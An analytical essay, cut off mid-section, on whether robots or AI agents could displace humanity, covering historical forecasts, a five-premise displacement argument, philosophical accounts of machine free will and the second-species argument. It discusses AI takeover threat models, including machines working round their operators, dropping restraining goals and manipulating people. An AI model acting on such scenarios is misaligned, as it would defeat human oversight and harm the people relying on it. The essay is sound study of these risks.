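# Could Robots with Free Will Become the Dominant Species? What the Argument for Human Displacement Requires

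## What the claim says and what "dominant species" could mean

The claim that robots could become the dominant species is a prediction that machines that think and choose for themselves will outnumber people, outcompete them and eventually displace them. The idea is older than the electronic computer. In a typical modern version, *Is humanity just a phase in a robotic evolution?*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2015, Prokopenko and Budden asked whether humanity is a stepping stone to "a sentient and dominant robot species" and compared people to clay crystals. One hypothesis about the origin of life is that such crystals gave the first organic molecules a way to copy themselves, until the molecules could do so without the clay.

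People often use several words in that prediction loosely. A robot is a machine with a body that senses and acts in the physical world. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps by observing, deciding and acting with little human direction. Either can exist without the other. A welding arm in a car plant may repeat a fixed path with no agent running it, and an agent that fixes bugs in a company's code has no body. Some authors use "robot" for both. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson applies the word to any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action, a definition broad enough to include a digital assistant.

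The narrower usage is useful because software and bodies can improve at different speeds. Prokopenko and Budden took their evidence from RoboCup, a robot football contest with separate leagues for physical robots and simulated players. Teams seldom transferred behaviours developed in simulation to physical robots, partly because robots are expensive to buy, maintain and transport. They concluded that robots with bodies would continue to lag behind software. This evidence comes from one contest as it stood in 2015, but it is a reason to check whether a forecast concerns software or robots with bodies.

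Autonomy is the ability to operate without step-by-step human direction. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy, but autonomy does not imply consciousness or free will. On a working definition, free will requires goal-directed agency, real alternatives to choose from, and control over the resulting action.

### Why machines are not a species

Biologists commonly define a species as a group of organisms that can breed with one another and produce fertile offspring. Other definitions also concern living things that inherit their traits from parents. Robots don't inherit traits this way, because factories build them from designs, and a new model's design may draw more on a competitor's product than on the model it replaces.

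*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, contrasts the lineages of living things with those of AI systems. In textbook Darwinian evolution, a few parents pass characteristics to their offspring, so lines of descent form a branching tree. AI developers borrow improvements from one another, which tangles the branches, and they can replace a whole system at once where evolution would modify it in small steps. Tangled branches alone do not set machines apart from living things, because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, bacteria often exchange genes sideways, and plants and animals occasionally do so across species boundaries. A plainer obstacle to calling machines a species is that they do not breed.

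"Species" is therefore a metaphor when people apply it to robots, and it brings assumptions with it. One is that machines form a single group with a common interest, so that a delivery robot in Shenzhen and a trading program in London are on the same side against people. Another is that they reproduce on their own. The full phrase "dominant species" also suggests that some species must always hold the top position in nature, and that a better one will take its place when it appears. Boudry and Friederich connect this idea with an outdated reading of Darwin, in which natural selection drives life towards ever greater complexity and intelligence, and machines are the next stage. Any of these assumptions might be true of some future machines, but a defender of the prediction has to argue for them rather than rely on the word "species".

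### Three senses of dominance

"Dominant" is no clearer. It can refer to numbers, to effect on the environment, or to the power to decide what happens to others.

Ants are dominant in numbers. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion of them. That is 2.5 million ants for every living person, according to Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, though their total biomass is only about a fifth of humanity's. The count is uncertain. Earlier estimates ranged from 10<sup>15</sup>, a figure that first appeared in a children's book, to 10<sup>17</sup>. Fayle and Klimes think the new estimate is probably too low, but even a higher count would not mean that ants are in control.

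Humans are the usual example of a species that is dominant in its effect on the environment. They make up 36% of the world's mammals by weight, their livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals just 5% (Our World in Data, *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock*, 2025). *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals still weighed about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, roughly 200 million tonnes each. Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half, though the older wild figures rest on limited data. People brought this about by clearing land, breeding better crops, making fertiliser and burning fossil fuels. Their own weight had little to do with it, since humans make up just 0.01% of all living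 matter (Our World in Data, *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life*).

Neither of these measures amounts to power, as cattle show. Cattle account for 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than people do, but farmers decide when the animals breed, what they eat and when they die. Dominance can mean this power to decide, which humans also have over many wild species, including gorillas, whose fate now depends on human choices. Our World in Data calls humans "the dominant species" because of their populations and their livestock, but most people who worry about robots have the power to decide in mind.

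### Forecasts from Butler to Warwick

The prediction in its evolutionary form goes back to Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. His letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863 (date from the chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*), and is reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it. He argued that they were giving machines more power to regulate themselves every year, and that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. He expected people to become like horses and dogs, subordinate but well looked after.

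Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they depended on people to feed them, repair them and above all make more of them. Without people, machines would be as badly off as people would be without animals. He could imagine machines that reproduced by themselves, but only in the very remote future. He still ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how much of this he meant. Two years later, the same newspaper published a piece that Butler presented as a whisky-fuelled dream. In it he called it a mistake to expect the machines' "final triumph over mankind" and wrote that machines were better understood as extra limbs that people add to their own bodies.

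The play that introduced the word "robot" also depicted human extinction. Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which premiered in Czechoslovakia in 1921, is named after Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that supplies artificial workers as cheap labour. The robots rebel and wipe out humanity. According to Ćirković (2021), in *Robot at 100*, Čapek's brother Josef suggested the name, from *robota*, a word for hard and usually forced labour. Čapek thought of his robots as biological machines, without the metal now associated with the word. Butler's difficulty about reproduction recurs at the end of the play, where the last surviving human helps the robots to procreate.

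By the 1980s, people who built intelligent machines were making the forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he expected machines to match human beings within forty years, or by 2028. After that, he wrote, human culture could develop independently of human biology, passing from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec's title refers to the machines as offspring, and some people in the industry still talk this way. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a dinner in Silicon Valley where the host congratulated his guests, who all worked in AI, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about biological procreation. The article relies on one unnamed guest's paraphrase, so the story is at most evidence of a mood among some people in the industry.

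Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, introduced the language of species to the debate. In *What If AI Succeeds*, de Garis (1989) predicted that one question would dominate the politics of the twenty-first century: "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" He called the machine candidates "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In his later paper *The Artilect War*, humanity splits bitterly over whether to build them. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* gives the case on each side. The "Cosmists" want to create the next dominant species, and the "Terrans" fear that artilects might one day exterminate people as pests. De Garis expects the killing to begin with a war between these two human camps over whether to build artilects, in which billions die.

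In 1998, Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, predicted that machines would soon be far more intelligent than people and would therefore rule them tyrannically.

The reply most relevant to all these forecasts came two years later from the University of Sussex. Whitby and Oliver (2000) concluded that robot domination is possible but "neither inevitable nor probable". Most of their paper is about distinguishing what is possible from what is inevitable.

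In *The possibility of robot domination*, Whitby and Oliver argue that a robot takeover is possible, against the social scientist Perri 6. He had argued that machines bent on taking over would need vast knowledge about the world, sound judgement, and the capacity to act together. He thought only "machine persons" who took a full part in human society could judge soundly and act together, and that the rise of such persons would look like ordinary politics. Whitby and Oliver grant that acquiring the knowledge would take a lot of resources, but they don't think this makes it impossible. They also see no proof that purely rational machines could never judge well or cooperate.

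None of this makes a takeover inevitable. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby and Oliver complain that forecasters assume machines that surpass people will also take over, when such machines might have nothing to do with people. Warwick makes this assumption because he treats intelligence as sufficient for power. Whitby and Oliver deny that it is, and add that almost nobody in the debate had explained why machines would want to rule.

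Their further claim, that a takeover is improbable, has weaker support. It relies on the state of AI in 2000, which they called very distant from what the forecasts required. It also relies on their trust, expressed in *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, that people in power will adopt the obvious safeguards. A reader can reject both grounds and still accept the distinction between a possible takeover and an inevitable one.

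### The argument in five premises

Turning the possibility into a prediction requires an argument, which the forecasters rarely set out in full. A complete version needs five premises.

1. Capability: machines come to exceed people in the abilities by which people control their surroundings.
2. Motive: such machines act against human interests and persist when people object, whatever the cause of their doing so.
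3. Reproduction: machines can maintain and multiply themselves without human labour.
4. Competition: machines use or take what people need, on a scale that reduces human numbers or means.
5. Failure of defence: people cannot stop the process in time, or choose not to.

Conclusion: machines displace human beings, who lose their numbers, their livelihood or their control because machines have taken their place.

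Each forecaster leaves part of this argument unstated. According to Whitby and Oliver, Warwick goes straight from the capability premise to a conclusion about tyranny. Butler thought capability was only a matter of time and that reproduction was what machines still lacked. De Garis's Terrans fear that the artilects will turn on humanity "for whatever reason", but do not give a motive. Perri 6's three conditions specify what capability would have to include. Whitby and Oliver treat the matter as crime prevention and speak of "motive, means and opportunity", which roughly correspond to motive, capability and failure of defence. They leave out reproduction and competition, which they do not need for their purposes because a tyrant can rule without reproducing or competing with his subjects for food.

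That last difference is one of outcome, and arguments about robots often run three outcomes together.

Machines might outnumber people. This requires nothing else on the list, since people could build all the machines. When Whitby and Oliver first presented their paper, somebody objected that technology is already everywhere and no takeover has followed. The example was electric motors, since most homes contain more of them than their owners would guess. In the notes to the paper, Whitby (2000) accepts that being everywhere is harmless in itself, but makes an exception for devices that run software and communicate with one another, because their functions can spread much faster.

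Machines might control people. A few systems with authority over money, electricity or weapons could be enough, and no one would have to die. Butler's domesticated humans are healthier than wild ones, but they still go where the machines send them. People might even give up control gradually for the sake of comfort, without any machine seeking it.

Or machines might replace people, doing what people now do while the human population dwindles or loses its means of living. *R.U.R.* ends this way, and Moravec described a gentler form of the same succession. This is the outcome for which the argument needs all five premises. A count of robots sold is relevant to the first outcome, and a program that ignores an instruction to stop is relevant to the second, but neither by itself is evidence that people are about to be replaced.

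## What free will in a machine would be, and whether the argument needs it

Free will does not appear in any of the five premises, although the prediction is usually about machines that choose for themselves. It may be implicit in one of them, most likely the motive premise, or the argument may not need it. To tell which, we need some idea of what free will in a machine would be, and philosophers don't agree on what it is even in people.

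Some definitions of free will require a free choice to override the laws of nature, or a free person to have controlled everything that ever shaped their character. By those definitions, people have no free will, and there is little left to ask about machines. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) thinks that ordinary life and the law use a less demanding standard. A judge who treats a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker is considering whether the person could choose and control what they did, not whether they broke the laws of physics.

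### Three conditions and how to test them

List turns this into more exact versions of the working definition's three conditions. Goal-directed behaviour counts as intentional agency only if it rests on something like beliefs and desires. Causal control over an action means that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. He calls real alternatives "alternative possibilities". He takes the three conditions together, perhaps with some fine-tuning, to be necessary and sufficient for free will, and applies them to people, animals and machines.

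To check a machine for these things, List adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which involves treating a thing as an agent with beliefs and goals and seeing how well that explains its behaviour. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict this way is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this definition depends too much on the observer. He treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive.

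Intentional agency requires stable internal states that function as beliefs and goals. Critics doubt that language models, the programs behind chatbots, have such states, because the models are trained to continue text and may give different users inconsistent answers. List replies that this training could produce accurate internal representations as a by-product, because they help with prediction. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that track places and dates. On this view, whether a given system has beliefs is largely an empirical question.

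The case for alternative possibilities comes from how we explain choices. A political scientist explaining why somebody voted for a party assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them, and picked one on that basis. If there had been no options, there would be no choice to explain. Questions about machines often have the same form, as when investigators ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping.

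Causal control requires two what-if claims to be true. Suppose a committee member raises an arm to vote yes. The arm would have stayed down without the intention to vote yes, and would still have gone up with that intention in slightly different circumstances. The intention therefore explains the movement better than any exact pattern of firing neurons does, because many slightly different patterns would have produced the same movement. A machine has causal control if its actions vary systematically with its goals and representations, and if these explain its behaviour better than its low-level code does.

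One can describe a simple chess program as choosing the legal move with the highest score, but one can describe it just as well as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. List therefore denies free will to the program, as well as to the thermostat, and reserves the term for systems that are clearly better explained as choosers than as mechanisms. This makes the verdict depend partly on how well people can explain mechanisms. If engineers found a simple low-level account of a system that had seemed to choose, List could say that only the evidence had changed and the system was as free as before, but it is less clear what the underlying fact would then be.

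Another doubt is that most AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, uses "agency" for a process and "agent" for a system built to be capable of it. Under those definitions, an idle machine can still be an agent.

### The objection that software is deterministic

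In a deterministic system, the present state allows only one next state. Much software is deterministic, so it seems that a program never has a real alternative.

One reply is that free will doesn't need alternatives. Porter (2024) takes this view in *Moral Agency in Silico*, using a definition drawn from Dennett that bases free will on responding to reasons. Porter gave language models moral dilemmas with randomness set to zero, so that the same prompt should always produce the same answer. The models still adjusted their judgements when Porter introduced new information or when inconsistencies emerged, and Porter counts this as a feature of free will. The experiment shows that a deterministic program can be sensitive to reasons. It is harder to tell from the models' answers whether they were deliberating or just complying with a request to think again.

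List can't use this reply, because his own definition includes alternatives. He relies instead on the difference between levels of description. Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a junction, believes the road is clear and wants to arrive on time. This is its state as an agent, M, and many exact states of its circuits amount to M. One of them, *s*<sub>1</sub>, might always lead to braking, and another, *s*<sub>2</sub>, might always lead to driving on. Each circuit state has exactly one future, but M has two possible futures because it is compatible with both circuit states. The car is then deterministic as a piece of electronics but not as an agent, and List holds that choice belongs to the level of agents.

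A sceptic will answer that the car is always in one exact circuit state, so only one thing could have happened, and that the second future appears only because the description leaves out detail. This seems to me the natural worry about List's account, but it applies to humans too, if their brains are deterministic. List points out that economics, history and the law all describe people at the higher level and could hardly do without it. He also cites a recent survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists, meaning they think free will and determinism can both be real.

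### Martela's two cases

List leaves open whether any existing system meets his conditions. Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that some do. His two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft with the help of a language model, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Such agents set themselves goals, break them into plans and change tactics in response to what happens. He concludes that the only workable way to explain either example is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks the result applies broadly to current agents that run on language models.

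The drone adds little evidence, because a fictional machine has whatever abilities its description gives it. Voyager is real, but it is a strong claim that no other explanation would work, and the same claim failed for the chess program.

Martela says these agents have "functional free will". He distinguishes this from "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect, and he does not claim that Voyager has physical free will or is conscious. List broadly agrees with him but rejects the distinction because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser version of something else. In List's view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

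A year earlier, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, had denied that language models were agents. They asked whether anything is "up to" a system. Pushing a glass off the table is up to a cat, but shedding hair is not, and exploring is not up to a Mars rover. In their model, an agent's own history, abilities and surroundings influence what it does. They suggested that language models might become agents with a suitable architecture and extra modules. This brings their view closer to Martela's than it first appears, since Martela is writing about models combined with memory, planning and execution units.

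### Stricter accounts

Some philosophers think free will requires a future that is not physically determined. In Azadi's version of this view, in *Naturalizing Free Will*, free will arises when a living system that maintains itself makes use of real indeterminacy in nature. On this account, random numbers would not be enough to give a machine free will, because it would also have to maintain itself.

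Others connect free will with unpredictability. List counts Krausová and Hazan (2013) among them. In *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence*, they asked whether an AI would need artificial free will to match or exceed human thinking. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (2018) describes a design in which the machine first picks an option predictably. A switch then either keeps that choice or hands it to a random function, which may select a different option or none, like a veto, but never invents a new one.

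It is hard to see why the switch would make the machine freer. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) includes the standard objection, that "random action is not the same as free action". List points out that his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, because he dislikes alcohol, but the order is still his choice. The best defence of unpredictability is a weaker claim, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He grants that unpredictability is not the same as free will, but he is inclined to think that free will requires one special kind of it, in which nobody could even assign reliable probabilities. He knows that many people reject this, and he would settle for some connection between unpredictability and free will.

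Another possibility is that free will requires special inner states. As List reports, the philosophers Floridi and Sanders restrict those states to human and perhaps superhuman beings. They still accept that artificial agents without free will can act, adapt and even count as moral agents. They also allow that such an agent could have acted differently had it chosen differently, so their disagreement with List is partly about what "free will" means.

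In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) distinguish between free will, its exercise, and the feeling of having it. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has. Exercising free will means choosing whichever of two or more options seems most useful, and a suitably built machine can do that. The feeling of free will arises because computation takes time. A robot considering a chess move doesn't yet know what it will play, even if the outcome is already certain. It does know that it has several moves to compare and that it will play the one it judges best. Blum and Blum think the robot can rightly believe it has free will while it is deciding.

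The biologist Keith Farnsworth (2017) sets the strictest requirement in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*. He says there must first be a self to do the choosing, and he looks for it in a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts exist only because the whole does. His model is a bacterial cell, because it makes its own components. A Mars rover depends on people for its materials, assembly and goal, so Farnsworth considers it an extension of its makers, like a sophisticated hammer. The rover and its design team together might qualify as a Kantian whole. If he is right, a robot with free will would already satisfy much of the reproduction premise, since it would have to build and maintain itself.

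The worry about Farnsworth's rover applies more generally. If a designer installed a machine's goals, the designer seems to be the real source of what it does. But people didn't choose their deepest goals either. To choose a goal deliberately, an agent must judge it by a higher goal, and Farnsworth argues that this series, in humans too, must end in a goal that the agent didn't choose and that came from chance, natural selection or design. Unlike evolution, though, a designer may install a goal specifically to get a particular act done, which could make the designer more to blame without making the act less harmful.

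### Whether displacement requires free will

The argument for displacement does not need free will, as plants and bacteria show. Japanese knotweed crowds out other plants by growing fast and shading them. When a patient takes an antibiotic, susceptible bacteria die and resistant ones can take over the space. Nobody supposes that the knotweed or the bacteria decided to displace their rivals. Even Farnsworth, who is willing to credit quite simple creatures with free will, suspects that a single cell cannot do the computation it requires, though he adds that this is not yet established.

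The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that people have no free will. *Undetermined* (2025), a reply to his book, quotes him as saying they have "no shred of agency." Most philosophers would disagree, but if he is right, people became dominant without free will, and machines could presumably do the same.

Someone who thinks free will matters could object that knotweed is a poor model for a robot. A gardener can find the roots and dig them out, and the plant can't work out what the gardener will do next, but a machine that pursues a goal might. This is a fair objection, since it shows that intentional agency, one of List's conditions for free will, affects how well a machine could persist against resistance. The argument still doesn't need free will, though. Floridi and Sanders deny that artificial agents need it and still describe them as adaptive. A machine that kept finding ways round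 its operators would be equally dangerous whether or not philosophers agreed that it had free will.

Free will is not sufficient for dominance either. List thinks great apes plausibly have the capacities that make up free will, but these have not made them dominant. He also argues that companies and other organised groups can have free will, because they pursue goals, choose between options and control what they do. Some companies do a great deal of harm, but many others keep their contracts and obey the law, and people can regulate or dissolve those that don't.

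An agent with free will could cooperate as well as fight, so the argument for conflict also needs a reason why the machine would want something incompatible with what people want. That reason might come from natural selection or from instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones. Either would need its own argument, and neither depends on free will.

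### What people usually mean by it

People who worry about robots with free will seldom have List's conditions in mind. Often they mean that a robot might refuse an order, which comes closest to the motive premise that machines persist when people object. A refusal can have many causes, including a fault or a safety rule that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian whatever the driver does. Whether it is good or bad depends on the order, since a machine such as an assassin drone is dangerous when it obeys. When Church authorities wanted Martin Luther to withdraw his criticism, he is supposed to have told them that he could do no other. List reads this as a free choice by a man who would not give up his values. A robot that refused to shoot civilians would deserve similar credit.

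Free will could also mean unpredictability, but something can be unpredictable without wanting anything, as a die is. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a short proof that people could not predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than they are. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption. The outcome of those decisions may still be easy to foresee. A person playing a much stronger chess program can't predict its next move but can be quite confident that it will win. Unpredictable machines would be harder to guard against, so this meaning of free will is relevant to the failure-of-defence premise, but it gives no reason to expect hostility.

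A machine that could revise its own goals would be more worrying, because it might start out harmless and later drop the goal that made it so. Philosophers often take this power to be the deeper kind of freedom. Farnsworth's example is a person who wants to drink a whole bottle of whisky but, knowing the consequences, overcomes the desire. The person rejects one desire for the sake of something that matters more, and on Farnsworth's argument a machine would likewise revise its lower goals to serve its highest one. If that highest goal included concern for people, revision might correct a designer's mistake, but otherwise it might remove a restraint. Lacking this freedom would not make a machine with a harmful goal any safer.

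Others use "free will" to mean consciousness, or subjective experience. List distinguishes the two. A being could in principle choose and control its actions without feeling anything, like the "zombie" in philosophers' thought experiments, which behaves like a person but has no experiences. A being could also have experiences without being able to do anything about them. Some philosophers disagree and think that agency itself requires consciousness. Whether a machine is conscious hardly matters for the motive premise, which concerns what the machine does, but it would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it.

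Autonomy is different again, and much more common. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe laboratories in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments for a robotic platform and uses the results to form new hypotheses, for long periods without human feedback. Such a laboratory is autonomous in the sense that it runs itself, but people decided what it is for. News about autonomous robots normally uses the word in this sense. Autonomy can also mean self-government, in which an agent lives by rules of its own making. This is far more demanding, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think it requires some form of consciousness.

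### What free will would change

Even if free will makes little difference to whether machines could displace people, it could still affect who is to blame for the displacement and what people could do about it. Fenyk (2026), a legal scholar and former vice-president of the Czech Constitutional Court, notes that criminal law traditionally rests on individual culpability and the primacy of free will. According to Aalto University, Martela thinks responsibility may move from developers to the agents themselves, so he wants developers to give the agents a moral compass from the start.

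That move would be premature for a machine that only met List's conditions. List and Martela agree that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. List adds that a responsible agent must be capable of moral thought, which most animals largely lack. He also reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that people should treat present machines as partners in a collaboration that humans start, supervise and manage. On that view, the humans remain answerable. Keeping them answerable also has a practical benefit, because a developer who could blame the machine would have less reason to prevent harm.

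Free will might also make robots easier to deal with, because people could bargain with them. They could not bargain with a mindless robot that spread like knotweed. A party to a bargain must want something, be able to keep or break the agreement, and control its actions through its decisions. These requirements roughly match List's three conditions for free will. He observes that giving people information and motives is usually a better way to influence them than interfering with their brains, and the same might hold for a machine whose actions depended on its goals.

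A machine that could make a bargain might still have no reason to keep it. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on us, but that reason would not apply to a machine that needed nothing from anyone. The machine's owner might also be able to overrule it. Blum and Blum describe how an engineer could install a component whose signals outweigh all others, so that the machine seizes up whenever it tries something forbidden, as Robby the Robot does in the film *Forbidden Planet*. They do not consider a decision autonomous when an outside operator controls it in this way. Anyone who made a deal with such a machine would in effect be making it with the operator.

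## Whether superior intelligence brings dominance

A machine that wanted to displace people would also need the ability to do so, and Warwick assumed that greater intelligence would provide it. The best-known argument for this assumption starts from what has happened to other animals since humans appeared.

### The second-species argument

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people "can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines (quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book). He calls this the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" (quoted in Butterick's *Domination*).

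AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) claims that people control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, for example, people tend to get it. It adds that if another "species" with better cognitive abilities appeared, people would lose control over the future, and concludes that this will happen because AI will become that species.

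The researcher Richard Ngo gives a more careful version in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do. Ngo is concerned with the particular tasks "by which we maintain and exert that control", and he divides the argument into four claims:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
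2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

He thinks there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is most confident of the first, then the fourth, the third and finally the second, so he has more doubts about what the machines would pursue than about whether they could win. He also says that humans succeeded partly through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", which a machine might not share.

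The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's shortest version of the argument has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it when he has only a couple of sentences to explain the worry. If there is time, he adds that people could not stop superintelligent machines whose goals conflicted with theirs. Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, but people get to build AGIs, and Carlsmith recognizes this as a weakness in the similar comparison with aliens on their way to Earth.

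The gorilla case shows that a species can end up at the mercy of another that never set out to rule it. But a single case is weaker evidence that intelligence was the cause, or that even greater intelligence would have the same effect.

### Intelligence among other animals

One objection AI Impacts lists is that intelligence doesn't seem to bring dominance among other animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is not clear that they dominate moths. Intelligence may bring control only above some threshold, where an animal can plan far ahead and build complicated tools. But humans are the only living species that has clearly crossed such a threshold, so we can't infer from animals how much extra power lies beyond the human level.

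In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones. Their example is the Late Devonian period, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction that killed off three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues know of no species other than humans that has exterminated a less intelligent one. They also reject the idea that species form a hierarchy with one at the top, and point out that biologists who write about dominance in animals usually mean relations between members of the same species.

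The Devonian plants are good evidence that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, much as knotweed can displace its neighbours without free will. But the second-species argument is that a large enough lead in intelligence is sufficient for control. The plants aren't evidence against that, and they never controlled other species in the sense of deciding what happened to them.

A defender of the argument can also say that most animals differ too little in intelligence for the difference to outweigh strength, poison or fast breeding. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a rhinoceros, but people have hunted rhinos close to extinction with weapons and vehicles that no rhino could understand. On this view, the human case is the relevant one because the gap in intelligence is so large. The defender still has to assume that a machine's lead over people would be comparable and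 in the same sort of abilities.

Richards and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on prehistory. They say one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat. They thought none of these applied to AI at the time, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials. A superintelligent system would presumably notice this and want to keep people alive. Only a fully automated economy, from mines to data centres, would remove the dependence, and each major step towards one would give people a "checkpoint" at which to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, count the appeal to checkpoints among the three most popular arguments against treating AI as a threat to human survival.

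A clever machine's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it would soon exterminate them. It is a weaker reason to think people would stay in charge, since kings depended on farmers for food and still ruled them.

Butterick, a lawyer and typographer, thinks a machine could use people in this way. It would need somebody to maintain the power grid, and people are plentiful and easy to manipulate, as internet advertising shows. He expects it to emerge by the simplest means, and therefore to be "brutally stupid" rather than superhuman. He thinks it could still reduce resistance by giving people things they like. He is speculating, and says he has no special authority. But if he is right, a machine would not need superior intelligence to gain control, and people who watch only for very clever machines could miss the danger.

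### What "more intelligent" has to mean

Another objection is that "cognitive abilities" is too broad. A calculator is better than any human at sums, and calculators are not dominant. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), lists the calculator among the arguments that "hardly merit refutation". Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives a reason to agree with him. He uses the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He then distinguishes systems that developers have optimised for each task from systems that can understand a new task with little or no preparation for it. A calculator can do only a narrow range of tasks and cannot learn new ones.

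The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answers that a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters, and that it might not need to do so to dominate them. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, including for sequences of digits, but that has not protected them from us.

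The chimpanzee example refutes Kelly's argument, but it also raises a problem for Russell. If short-term memory doesn't matter for control, other abilities may not matter either, including some at which machines excel. A machine could outperform people on many tests and still lack the one ability it needed to gain control. The second-species argument therefore requires an account of which abilities confer control, which the general word "intelligence" doesn't supply.

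Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) separates computation, inventiveness and agency, and argues that a machine could have any of these without the others. Its view that AI had made no progress on agency is out of date. Its argument that people could also use machines that calculate and invent without agency has held up better. If they can, rebel machines would have no natural advantage, and the fair comparison is between AI agents and people equipped with the best AI tools. The gorillas, by contrast, had no tools that could match human ones. How reassuring this is depends on whether people can still direct and check their tools when the tools are better than they are.

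### Culture and the collective brain

AI Impacts raises the strongest objection to the simple version of the argument, which is that people may dominate because they communicate and store information through culture and artefacts, not because each of them is so clever. The chief defender of this view is Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about it in *Joseph Henrich*.

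European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often starved where local foragers had lived well for thousands of years. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the foragers, but nobody had taught them what to eat or how to prepare it. Bitter cassava, for example, contains cyanide. Rinsing improves the taste, but anyone who keeps eating rinsed cassava slowly accumulates the poison. South American peoples developed a long process that makes it safe. When the plant reached Africa without the process, people prepared it badly and became ill.

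Henrich argues that families who prepared cassava more thoroughly were healthier, others copied them, and the method improved over generations without anyone having to work out the chemistry. People can use such a method without understanding why it works. Researchers found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, knew some of the mechanics of their bows but not why the compression of the wood was important.

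Culture can also decay. The Dorset people of the Arctic spread out, lost contact with one another and began to lose technology. The Inuit, who were better connected and had bows, dogs and sleds, then replaced them. Henrich calls a population that shares ideas a "collective brain", and he thinks larger and better-connected populations usually invent more.

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, support part of this with an experiment in which people and computer-controlled learners produced virtual artefacts. Individual reasoning was important for innovation, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could make in the same time. Groups did best when information about others' work was easy to get and the population was large and only partly connected. A computer task is very different from surviving in the Arctic, but it separates the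 individual's contribution from the group's, which is seldom possible with historical evidence.

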